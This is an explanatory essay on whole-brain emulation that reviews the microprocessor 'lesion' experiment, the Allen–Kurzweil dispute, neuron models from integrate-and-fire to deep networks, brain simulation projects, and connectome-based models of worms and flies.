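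In mice, researchers have recorded the activity of at most about a million neurons in the cortex, or about 1% of the brain. Recording more is difficult because light scatters in the brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, but they see no comparable physical barrier to scanning, because dead tissue can be scanned slowly. Measurement of brain chemistry is further behind in every animal, with sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that adjust neurons' behaviour.

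If nobody can record most of a human brain's neurons, modellers will have to learn to infer how each one behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning that relationship in small animals, where researchers can collect both structural and activity data, and then applying it to larger ones. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that the relationship is the same in mammals as in fish and flies.

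### The microprocessor experiment

To test how much complete recordings and a perfect connectome would help neuroscientists, Jonas and Kording studied a processor that engineers already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I. A close variant, the 6507, ran the Atari Video Game System.

The Visual6502 team had already made the equivalent of a connectome for the chip. They dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, took 72 overlapping photographs through a light microscope, and traced the wires with software and by hand. They found 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip. They could not photograph the layer that shows another 1,018 transistors of a simpler kind, so they inferred those from the layout of the circuit.

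The resulting simulator tracked the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It was accurate enough to start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* and draw their opening frames. It ran at about 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with around a million on the original hardware, so it was too slow for anyone to play. Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour and the transistors as neurons, then applied standard neuroscience methods.

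In a lesion experiment modeled on studies of brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still produce the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each of the 186 transistors helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that only one game happened to need while starting up, though a careless researcher might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

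The other methods gave similarly misleading results. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching on as a spike and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the pixel on the screen. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the five examples they showed had any direct role in setting it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like a brain's, but these were side effects of the computation. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip had only one physical type.

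Some results were correct but incomplete. A method for finding the few patterns that underlie a large recording picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another method, which tests whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) affect the accumulator, where results collect. When the chip ran *Pitfall*, this method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A newcomer could not have learned from any of these results that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

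The experiment supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that emulating a brain requires understanding its parts but not the whole. The simulator ran because it reproduced the transistors and their connections, and it would have run just as well if nobody had known what an adder was. The failed analyses were all attempts to explain how the processor worked, which an emulation doesn't require.

But the Visual6502 team knew in advance how a transistor works. A transistor is a simple switch with three terminals, and the same input always gives the same output. If they had known only the wiring, they would have had a detailed picture of the chip but couldn't have simulated it. Neurons are noisy and come in many types, and Jones and Hanson disagree about which of their properties matter. The team also used their knowledge of chip design to fill in the 1,018 transistors they couldn't see. A brain scan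 will have similar gaps, for example in receptors and ion channels, and there are no design rules to fill them.

### Is a brain enough like a chip?

Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising from processors to brains. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains work more slowly than processors and in parallel. These differences mostly make the brain harder to understand, so they give little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

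A better objection is that a processor is a general-purpose machine. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* mostly in its code, so destroying parts of the processor was never likely to reveal much about either game. Animal brains are more specialised, at least in places. Jonas and Kording note that destroying a single fly neuron called H1, or certain neurons in a worm, can markedly change behaviour, which is good evidence that those neurons have specific functions. The compass circuit is another success that the chip experiment would not have led anyone to expect.

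Neuroscientists also design experiments to isolate one function at a time, whereas the chip only started up games. Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, and that knowing about adders would have let them search for one. Researchers came to understand the fly's compass this way, because theorists had already described what such a circuit should look like. *Neuroscience needs behavior*, a 2017 article by John Krakauer and colleagues, discusses the experiment in arguing against trying to infer the processes behind behaviour from the hardware alone.

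Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the separate problem that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules the way a chip does, with transistors forming gates, and gates forming adders and registers. If it doesn't, better methods for finding modules won't help explain it. Emulation would be less affected because it copies only the lowest level.

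The experiment is therefore best read as a test of analysis methods, as Jonas describes it in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. It shows that those methods can give convincing but misleading results even with perfect data, though not that they always do.

### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and, in 2003, founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science. The article responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that AI would far surpass human intelligence by 2045 because technology improves exponentially.

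AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each answer reveals further variation to explain. They thought the same brake would slow AI research.

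On duplication, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as saying that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because we also need to know how everything functions together. The microprocessor example suggests that we need less than this, since a complete diagram and a rule for each part were enough to simulate the chip. But AI Impacts also attributes a narrower point to them, that a good scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave, and the microprocessor example supports it.

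Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He disputed Allen's emphasis on evolution having shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing. Kurzweil argued that the brain can't contain that much separate design because the instructions for growing it have to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for only about a thousandfold of that gain.

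The genome argument limits how much information is needed to grow a brain, given a living cell to read the genome and years of experience for the brain to learn from. It constrains the finished wiring very little, so an emulation would still need the scan. It gives some reason to hope that a learning system can have a short description, which would help ordinary AI.

Lincoln Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) instead gives the standard case for emulation, that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. Allen's narrower point about the parts is an objection to this argument.

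AI Impacts judged that nobody could settle the dispute without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. There are now some figures for the tools of brain science. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Kurzweil was right to expect steady exponential improvement like this, but explanations of the brain haven't improved to match, as Allen predicted. As of 2026, no one has a general theory of the brain, and neither duplication nor a detailed scientific understanding of it looks close.

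Allen was wrong about building AI from scratch. Ordinary AI has advanced far faster than he expected, without the detailed theory of the mind he thought it would need. His complexity brake does seem to affect anyone trying to explain the resulting systems. Jonas and Kording remarked in 2017 that complex artificial networks were still "completely opaque", but engineers trained better ones anyway. Kurzweil was closer on the pace of AI, though he had expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and most of it came from training on data.

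## How simple a model of one brain cell can be

The simulation of the 6502 chip used an exact rule for the transistor. Emulating a brain requires choosing a model of the neuron, and the options range from a single equation to several thousand. Hanson's argument is strongest if a model near the simple end is good enough.

### From one equation to thousands

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest that produces spikes. It treats the cell as a container that fills with charge and slowly leaks:

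τ dV/dt = −V + RI

Here V is the voltage above its resting level, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and the time constant τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold θ, the model registers a spike and V goes back to zero. With a steady input, starting from rest, the first spike comes at:

t = τ ln(RI / (RI − θ))

Suppose the time constant is 20 milliseconds, the resistance 100 megohms, the input 0.2 nanoamps and the threshold 15 millivolts above rest. Then RI is 20 millivolts, and t is 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds. If the current stays on, the model fires about 36 times a second. Below 0.15 nanoamps it never fires, because the leak balances the input before the voltage reaches the threshold.

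Many real neurons fire more slowly as a steady input continues, and some fire in bursts. This model can do neither, because each spike erases the effect of everything before it. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich added a second variable, for recovery after a spike, and found that the new model could reproduce most of the firing patterns seen in cortex by changing just four numbers. But his model has no ion channels, so its numbers don't correspond to anything a scan could measure.

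The Hodgkin–Huxley equations do have channels:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the sodium current, the potassium current and a leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop flowing. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation such as dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m, where α and β are the rates at which gates open and close at a given voltage. The gates respond to the voltage and also change it, and this feedback produces the spike without a threshold added by hand. The original version has only two kinds of gated channel and treats the cell as a single point.

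To represent the branches, modellers divide the cell into compartments, give each its own channels, and let current flow between neighbours in proportion to the difference in voltage. A model can have thousands of compartments, though two to five may be enough for many purposes. Zanichelli and colleagues give rough figures for the computation these models need.

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per simulated millisecond | Main omissions |
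|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 4 to 40 | Bursts, shifting thresholds, channels, cell shape |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and recovery | 10 to 40, or up to thousands for high accuracy | Channels, cell shape |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and three gates | A few hundred to over 1,000 | Cell shape, most channel types |
| Compartments | Voltage and gates in every compartment | Grows with the number of compartments | Most of the chemistry inside the cell |

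Richard Jones considers the molecule the basic level, which is below all of these. Typical simulations of individual atoms cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on high-performance hardware, but a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. If emulation required this level of detail, emulating even one neuron would be infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to help only indirectly, by supplying numbers for simpler models.

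### What a simple model gets right about a real cell

In 2006, Renaud Jolivet, Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues tested a threshold model only slightly more elaborate than the one above, in which the threshold rose after each spike and then drifted back. They injected a fluctuating current into 24 neurons in slices of rat cortex, then gave the model the same current. When the current fluctuated strongly, the model predicted up to 75% of the spikes to within two milliseconds. Some of the remaining error arose because neurons don't respond identically each time they receive the same input.

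This is good evidence for Hanson, but it has one large gap. The experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, whereas in a living brain nearly all excitatory input arrives on the dendrites. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that dendrites in human cortical tissue removed during surgery produce a spike that is largest when the input only just reaches threshold and shrinks as the input grows. A branch like this could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which an integrate-and-fire neuron that only sums its inputs cannot do.

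### Replacing one neuron with a deep network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much dendrites add by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate a neuron. They fed random input to a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from rat cortex, recorded its output, and trained networks of different sizes to predict the voltage and spikes one millisecond at a time.

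As a check, the researchers first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, which needed a single artificial unit. The pyramidal cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. That network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 for predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the cell needs five to eight layers.

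Most of the extra depth came from one molecule, the NMDA receptor. It passes current only if the neurotransmitter glutamate has reached it and the surrounding membrane is already at a raised voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of nearby synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer did equally well. A single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units.

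Because spikes are rare, a network can score 0.991 and still predict many false spikes relative to the number of real ones. In the integrate-and-fire test, the researchers set the network to predict a false spike in 0.2% of milliseconds, or about two a second, for a model neuron that fired about twice a second. Many of these were probably real spikes placed a few milliseconds early or late, but in a large network such errors could add up.

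The more basic limitation is that the network was trained to imitate the best equations of 2011 for a rat's neuron, rather than the neuron itself. Anything those equations omit is missing from the network too, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard a real neuron is to imitate. The layer count is also an upper bound, since a smaller network might work if someone found the right way to train it.

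The need for seven layers does little to weaken Hanson's argument, which is about how much people have to know. The detailed model is still fairly short to describe, because it consists of a cell's shape and about a dozen kinds of channel, with the same equations repeated in every compartment. This is true even if a layered network needs a great many weights to match it. The network also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the equations it replaced, so an emulation could use such networks to save computing.

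The same laboratory has since compared species. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained a fixed three-layer network on 12 models of human neurons and 12 of rat neurons, and scored each cell by how badly the network did:

complexity = ½ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − A))

where A is the same spike score as before. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The Hebrew University's announcement of the journal version in July 2026, which AlphaGalileo carried, presents this as a possible reason for human intelligence. But the logarithm makes the gap look wide. Converted back, the averages correspond to spike scores of about 0.994 and 0.997, so a network of only three layers imitated both kinds of cell rather well. These too were models, and part of the difference comes from the values chosen for human NMDA receptors, on which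 the experimental literature isn't unanimous.

They found that the total surface area of a cell's dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in complexity. This result is encouraging for emulation because a scan can measure surface area.

### Many settings, one rhythm

After choosing the equations, a modeler still has to find the numbers that go into them. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied this problem in 2004, using a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Its cells fire in a fixed, repeating order. They built a three-cell model of the circuit and ran more than 20 million versions, each with a different combination of cell properties and synaptic strengths. Roughly 450,000 of them, about 2%, produced a rhythm within the range found in real lobsters. The settings varied widely among these successful versions. A synapse could be weak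 in one and many times stronger in another, with the rest of the circuit compensating.

This is partly good news for emulation. If a lobster can digest its food with any of several hundred thousand settings, a modeller doesn't need to measure every channel exactly. The finding also supports Hanson's claim that working brains tolerate small errors.

Matching a circuit's activity does not prove that a model is right. Two circuits with the same rhythm at rest may behave differently when the animal warms up or a drug blocks one of the channels, and an emulation will have to work in conditions its builders never recorded. This is one reason Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch neurons on and off, in addition to recordings.

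Averaging measurements across animals can also produce a model that doesn't work. Suppose a circuit works only when two conductances multiply to 12. Animals with 2 and 6 or with 6 and 2 are healthy, but their average is 4 and 4, which multiplies to 16. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues found a real case in 2002, when a model neuron built from average conductances did not behave like the neurons the averages came from. Schons expects the first brain emulations to pool data from many animals, so their builders will have to keep track of which values occur together.

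A scan may directly supply some of the numbers a cell model needs. Holler and colleagues electrically measured the strength of synapses in mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size predicts its strength. Nobody has shown anything comparable for most ion channels.

### How many kinds of cell

*Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, argues that cell types make the task finite. In principle, every neuron has its own arrangement of channels, and if those differences mattered, measuring one neuron would reveal nothing about the next. Seung hopes that neurons of the same type behave alike, as resistors do, so that modellers can list the types and write one model for each.

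The list of human brain cell types is long but manageable. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas based on more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the human brain. They sorted the cells by which genes were active and found 461 broad clusters of neurons and other cells, which they divided into 3,313 finer ones. A mouse atlas from the same year has about 5,300 clusters, but both counts depend on how finely each team divided the cells.

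At a generous 1,000 numbers per type, the human parts list would come to 3.3 million numbers, which would fit on at most two dozen floppy disks. The wiring takes about a petabyte. By this estimate, C, the size of the cell models, is tiny compared with D, the scan data. In the worm, by contrast, Seung points out that the 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron may need its own model. This may be partly why such a small animal has been so hard to emulate.

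This estimate assumes that cells of one type share the same parameter values, and the lobster work gives reason to doubt this. In crabs, where researchers can find the same neuron in every animal, the activity of a given channel gene in that neuron varies two- to fourfold between individuals. If mammals are similar, a cell's type will determine its equations, but many of the values in them will have to come from the individual brain. Gene activity is also an indirect guide to how a cell fires, since cells within one cluster may fire differently and two clusters may fire identically.

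### Neuromodulators and glia

Even a correct cell model has to change its behaviour with the surrounding chemistry. Cells in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, fire in bursts during deep sleep. When acetylcholine or noradrenaline reaches them, certain potassium channels close and the resting voltage rises. With their wiring unchanged, they then pass on their input as single, evenly spaced spikes instead of bursts.

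A modeller can handle one such chemical by making a conductance depend on its concentration, but there are many to handle. Brains use hundreds of neuropeptides, small protein-like signals that often act for minutes because no dedicated mechanism clears them away. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worms lacking particular neuropeptides show many behavioural defects, and that in flies these chemicals regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. Some signals also leak out of one synapse and affect neurons that have no connection to it, so a wiring diagram omits them. The best staining methods can show a little over 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain, but Schons allows that an accurate neuron model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

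The human brain has about as many glia, its non-neuronal cells, as neurons. Textbooks long described glia as cells that support neurons by feeding them and cleaning up after them. Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found a clear counterexample in zebrafish larvae in 2019. They put the fish in a virtual environment where swimming didn't move them forward. After a while the fish gave up and stayed still for some time before trying again. Neurons that release noradrenaline signalled each failure, and glial cells called radial astrocytes computed a running total of the failures in the form of a rising calcium level. When the researchers disabled these astrocytes, the fish kept struggling, and when they activated them, the fish stopped.

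So a model with neurons alone would get this behaviour wrong. Including glia might add little computation, because the astrocytes' signal builds up over many seconds and across many cells, and a few slow variables for each patch of tissue could be enough to capture it. No one has shown this for mammals.

### Memory and computing power

Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, uses 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and needs one to ten million operations a second. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues use 15 to 30 kilobytes and 0.3 to 4 million operations per neuron. With that much memory per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which is within Schons's estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes.

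The processing figures for single neurons don't multiply up to the whole-brain estimate as closely. The human estimate of 10 billion billion operations a second works out at more than 100 million per neuron, and synapses probably explain the gap. If a program updates 2,000 synapses every tenth of a millisecond, it performs 20 million updates a second for each neuron. If it updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, once a second, it performs 2,000 updates a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this event-driven approach to cut the total by orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller when many neurons are active at once, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons still need continuous updating.

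These estimates are for models with at most five compartments per neuron and no glia, neuromodulators or long-term plasticity. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail, and the biological uncertainty behind that range remains. Existing hardware is already fast enough for the lower end. With its first 100,000 chips, xAI's Colossus cluster had a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Moving the data is harder. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold.

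### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for experiments on synapses, started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a model of about 31,000 neurons from rat cortex. The most recent large release has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

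The cells are among the most realistic in any large network model, with many compartments and channels fitted to recordings, but the wiring is largely guesswork. The team placed computer-generated copies of real neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches passed close together, and then removed connections until the density matched measurements. Seung objected that this method assumes neighbouring neurons connect more or less at random, which connectome studies had already begun to contradict.

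His other complaint was that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success. The later models did reproduce some experimental results, such as the timing of cortical responses to a touched whisker and the effects of silencing chosen cells. But the modelled area isn't the one that handles whiskers, and the team had already used two of the five laboratory experiments it recreated to calibrate the model. The project, which ended in 2024, showed that software can build and run millions of detailed model cells, but not that the simulated tissue computes what a rat's cortex computes.

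The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 to extend this approach to people, with a ten-year programme and an advertised budget of a billion euros. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter threatening a boycott, partly because they thought a full simulation was premature. After mediation, Markram lost his leading role, and the project turned towards brain atlases, medical modelling and shared computing services. It ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, having spent about 600 million euros. Its record is better evidence about overpromising than about whether emulation is possible, because it had largely stopped trying to build a simulated brain.

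A 2020 model from the Allen Institute bears more directly on how much detail a cell needs. Yazan Billeh, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues built two versions of a patch of mouse visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons and identical wiring. One version used compartment models for the 52,000 cells at its centre, and the other used point neurons throughout. After tuning, both matched the firing rates of real mice about equally well, which favours simple cells, at least for average firing rates over short periods. The model also illustrates the lobster problem. In 2023 a group that again included Billeh and Arkhipov checked the detailed version against a different measurement, the flow of current between cortical layers. It didn't match until they changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas.

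### The Fudan simulation

The 2024 Fudan model had as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan and its cells were close to the simple end of the range. Each was an integrate-and-fire neuron with four kinds of receptor and about 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The longest run covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers tuned the model until its predicted blood-flow signals resembled those of a person in a scanner. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the correlation between the predicted and real signals was above 0.98 in the regions that received input and 0.75 across the cortex. The model's predictions of how people would rate emotional images correlated with the real ratings at 0.66.

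Such figures constrain the neurons very little. The scan divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each with about two million neurons on average, and yielded one slowly changing signal per cube. Countless arrangements of two million neurons would produce the same signal. The achievement was in engineering. It showed that a large cluster of graphics processors can hold and run a spiking network of this size, and that communication between the chips limits its speed.

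### Networks that learn a whole region

Some researchers skip the cell model. In April 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a paper in Nature on a deep network that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares the network to a flight simulator, saying scientists could try out experiments on it before doing them on animals.

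The researchers trained the network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. One part of the network estimates what reached the mouse's retina, given where its eyes were pointing. Another tracks its running and the state of its pupils. A shared core turns all this into visual features, and a final stage uses them to predict each neuron's activity. After training the core on eight mice, the researchers froze it and fitted only the outer parts to a new mouse, which gave better predictions than training from scratch. The network also predicted responses to kinds of image that were not in its training data, and its description of each neuron's responses helped to predict the neuron's anatomical type. According to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, Tolias's group is now training larger models, with about a billion parameters, on combined recordings of activity,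 vision and behaviour.

These models are simulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, however accurate they become. The predicted neurons don't affect one another. Deleting one from the final stage leaves the predictions for the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse changes the activity of the cells it connects to. Eight mice with different wiring share a single core, so it can't be a copy of any one mouse's circuit.

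The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained is just as opaque, but it models a single cell. Billions of such networks, connected according to a real connectome, could still count as a cell-level emulation, because each would send its spikes to the same neighbours as the neuron it replaced.

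## From wiring diagram to behaviour in the worm and the fly

Cell models are of little use to an emulation without a connectome to link them. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published the first complete connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the team combined data from more than one animal, so the map describes a generalised worm rather than an individual. Researchers have since mapped more individuals of this species than of any other, but nobody has fully emulated one.

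### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Modellers still lack many of the measurements they need. The map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. Knowing which chemical a neuron releases helps, though not always. The worm's temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the molecular equipment to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

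Neuropeptides also bypass the wiring, drifting to any neuron that has the right receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the possible routes by matching the neurons that make each peptide with those that can detect it. The map shows which neurons could communicate this way, but not how strongly or when they do.

Recordings could supply some of the missing numbers, but even the best recordings of a moving worm cover only about half its neurons. When a recorded neuron becomes active, modellers often can't tell whether the cause was another recorded neuron or an unrecorded one.

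### Measured signals compared with the wiring

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a brief pulse at one neuron and filmed the others. Each worm received at most about 80 pulses, but by pooling data from 113 worms they covered 186 of the head's 188 neurons and 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs.

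Only 1,310 pairs of neurons, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs joined by a synapse showed no measurable signal, while some neurons responded strongly where the wiring predicted almost no response.

A signal can take many routes through a network, so counting the synapses between two neurons is not a fair way to predict the response. The researchers therefore built a simulation from the connectome, with signs estimated from gene activity and standard assumptions about how neurons behave. They stimulated its neurons one at a time and scored the predictions like this:

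R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a measured response, ŷ is the predicted one and ȳ is the average of all measured responses. Perfect predictions would score 1. The simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average for every pair would have been more accurate.

The researchers then let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the map, without adding new ones. The predictions improved but were still poor, so wrong strengths and signs were only part of the problem. Predictions were also somewhat better for mutant worms that can't release peptides normally. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that those neurons communicate entirely outside synapses. The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, and they are weak. Based on the wiring, three types of neuron were expected not to respond to RID, but they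 responded strongly in ordinary worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants.

The wiring still had some predictive value. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. The simulation may have failed partly because its assumptions about the neurons were wrong. The engineered worms were also unusual, crawling at a fifth of normal speed or less even when free to move.

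Randi and colleagues add that diffusing peptides may suit a very small animal. In a mammal, peptides have further to travel and so may act more slowly or weakly. If so, wiring could predict more in a larger brain than it does in a worm, and the failure to emulate the worm's 302 neurons would be a poor guide to how hard it will be to emulate other animals.

A map made by stimulating neurons and recording the responses predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring diagram did. Modellers can therefore use such measurements to make up for some of what a scan leaves out.

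### Simulated worms

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm. Its members have written a detailed simulation of the worm's muscles and the fluid around them, and separate models of its neurons. The simulated body can crawl when programmers supply the wave of muscle contractions. The neuron models have not yet produced the worm's normal behaviour by themselves.

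BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao, Tiejun Huang and colleagues published in 2024, connects a brain model to a simulated body in a closed loop. The brain model covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, those most involved in sensing and crawling, and divides each into compartments. The researchers adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings. They also fitted the link from the motor neurons' voltages to muscle contractions. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do.

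BAAIWorm is the more complete embodied model of the two, but its zigzag path is weak evidence that its neurons work like a worm's. The researchers fitted both the connections and the link to the muscles, and many different settings might have produced the same path.

A narrower model allows a stricter comparison. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of only a core group of neurons that help control forward and backward crawling. Its developers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the results with the map from Randi and colleagues, so they checked how the neurons affect one another as well as how the worm moves.

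### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The 2024 map of the female fly's brain gave modellers a much larger connectome to test. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of it into a working network of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire cell with the same settings. When one neuron fires, its effect on another depends only on the connectome and on a prediction of which chemical the neuron releases:

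effect = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275, and took the rest from earlier work on flies. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

They mainly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire, and adding bitter taste suppressed the firing. The response to sugar is weak evidence for the model on its own, because the researchers had chosen the 0.275 to produce it. But when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the response did depend on the real wiring.

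A better test used 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The researchers activated each type in the model to see whether MN9 fired, then used light to activate the same type in living flies to see whether the proboscis extended.

| Model's prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stays silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but answering "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, because most types don't affect the proboscis. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Ten of the 11 were correct, and they included ten of the 14 types that do affect the proboscis.

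The model's errors help to show what the wiring diagram lacks. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses the feeding circuit. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no activity to inhibit. Usnea, another cell type the model missed, seems to need neuropeptides.

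This model gives Hanson's view some support. It uses one of the simplest cell models available, the same for every neuron, and still makes correct predictions about individual cell types. But feeding is a short reflex, so this success doesn't show that such simple cell models would be enough for behaviour that depends on memory or mood. The model also arguably falls short of the minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues define, because the only difference between cell types it represents is whether they excite or inhibit.

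### Fifty versions of the fly's visual system

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used training to find the neurons' settings, instead of giving every neuron the same ones. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the brain that detects motion. This region repeats the same circuit hundreds of times across the field of view, so they could assume that neurons of one type share the same properties. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million if the connections had also been unknown.

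They connected the network to a small decoder and trained both to estimate how things were moving in video clips. The decoder received input from only one instant at a time, so any comparison between past and present had to happen in the fly network. The researchers ran the training 50 times and got 50 sets of values. None of the training data came from recordings of flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models' neurons with results from 26 earlier studies of living flies, concentrating on the ten models that did best at the motion task. This choice was fair because it didn't depend on how well the models matched the flies. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the neurons respond more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that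 two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect the direction of motion.

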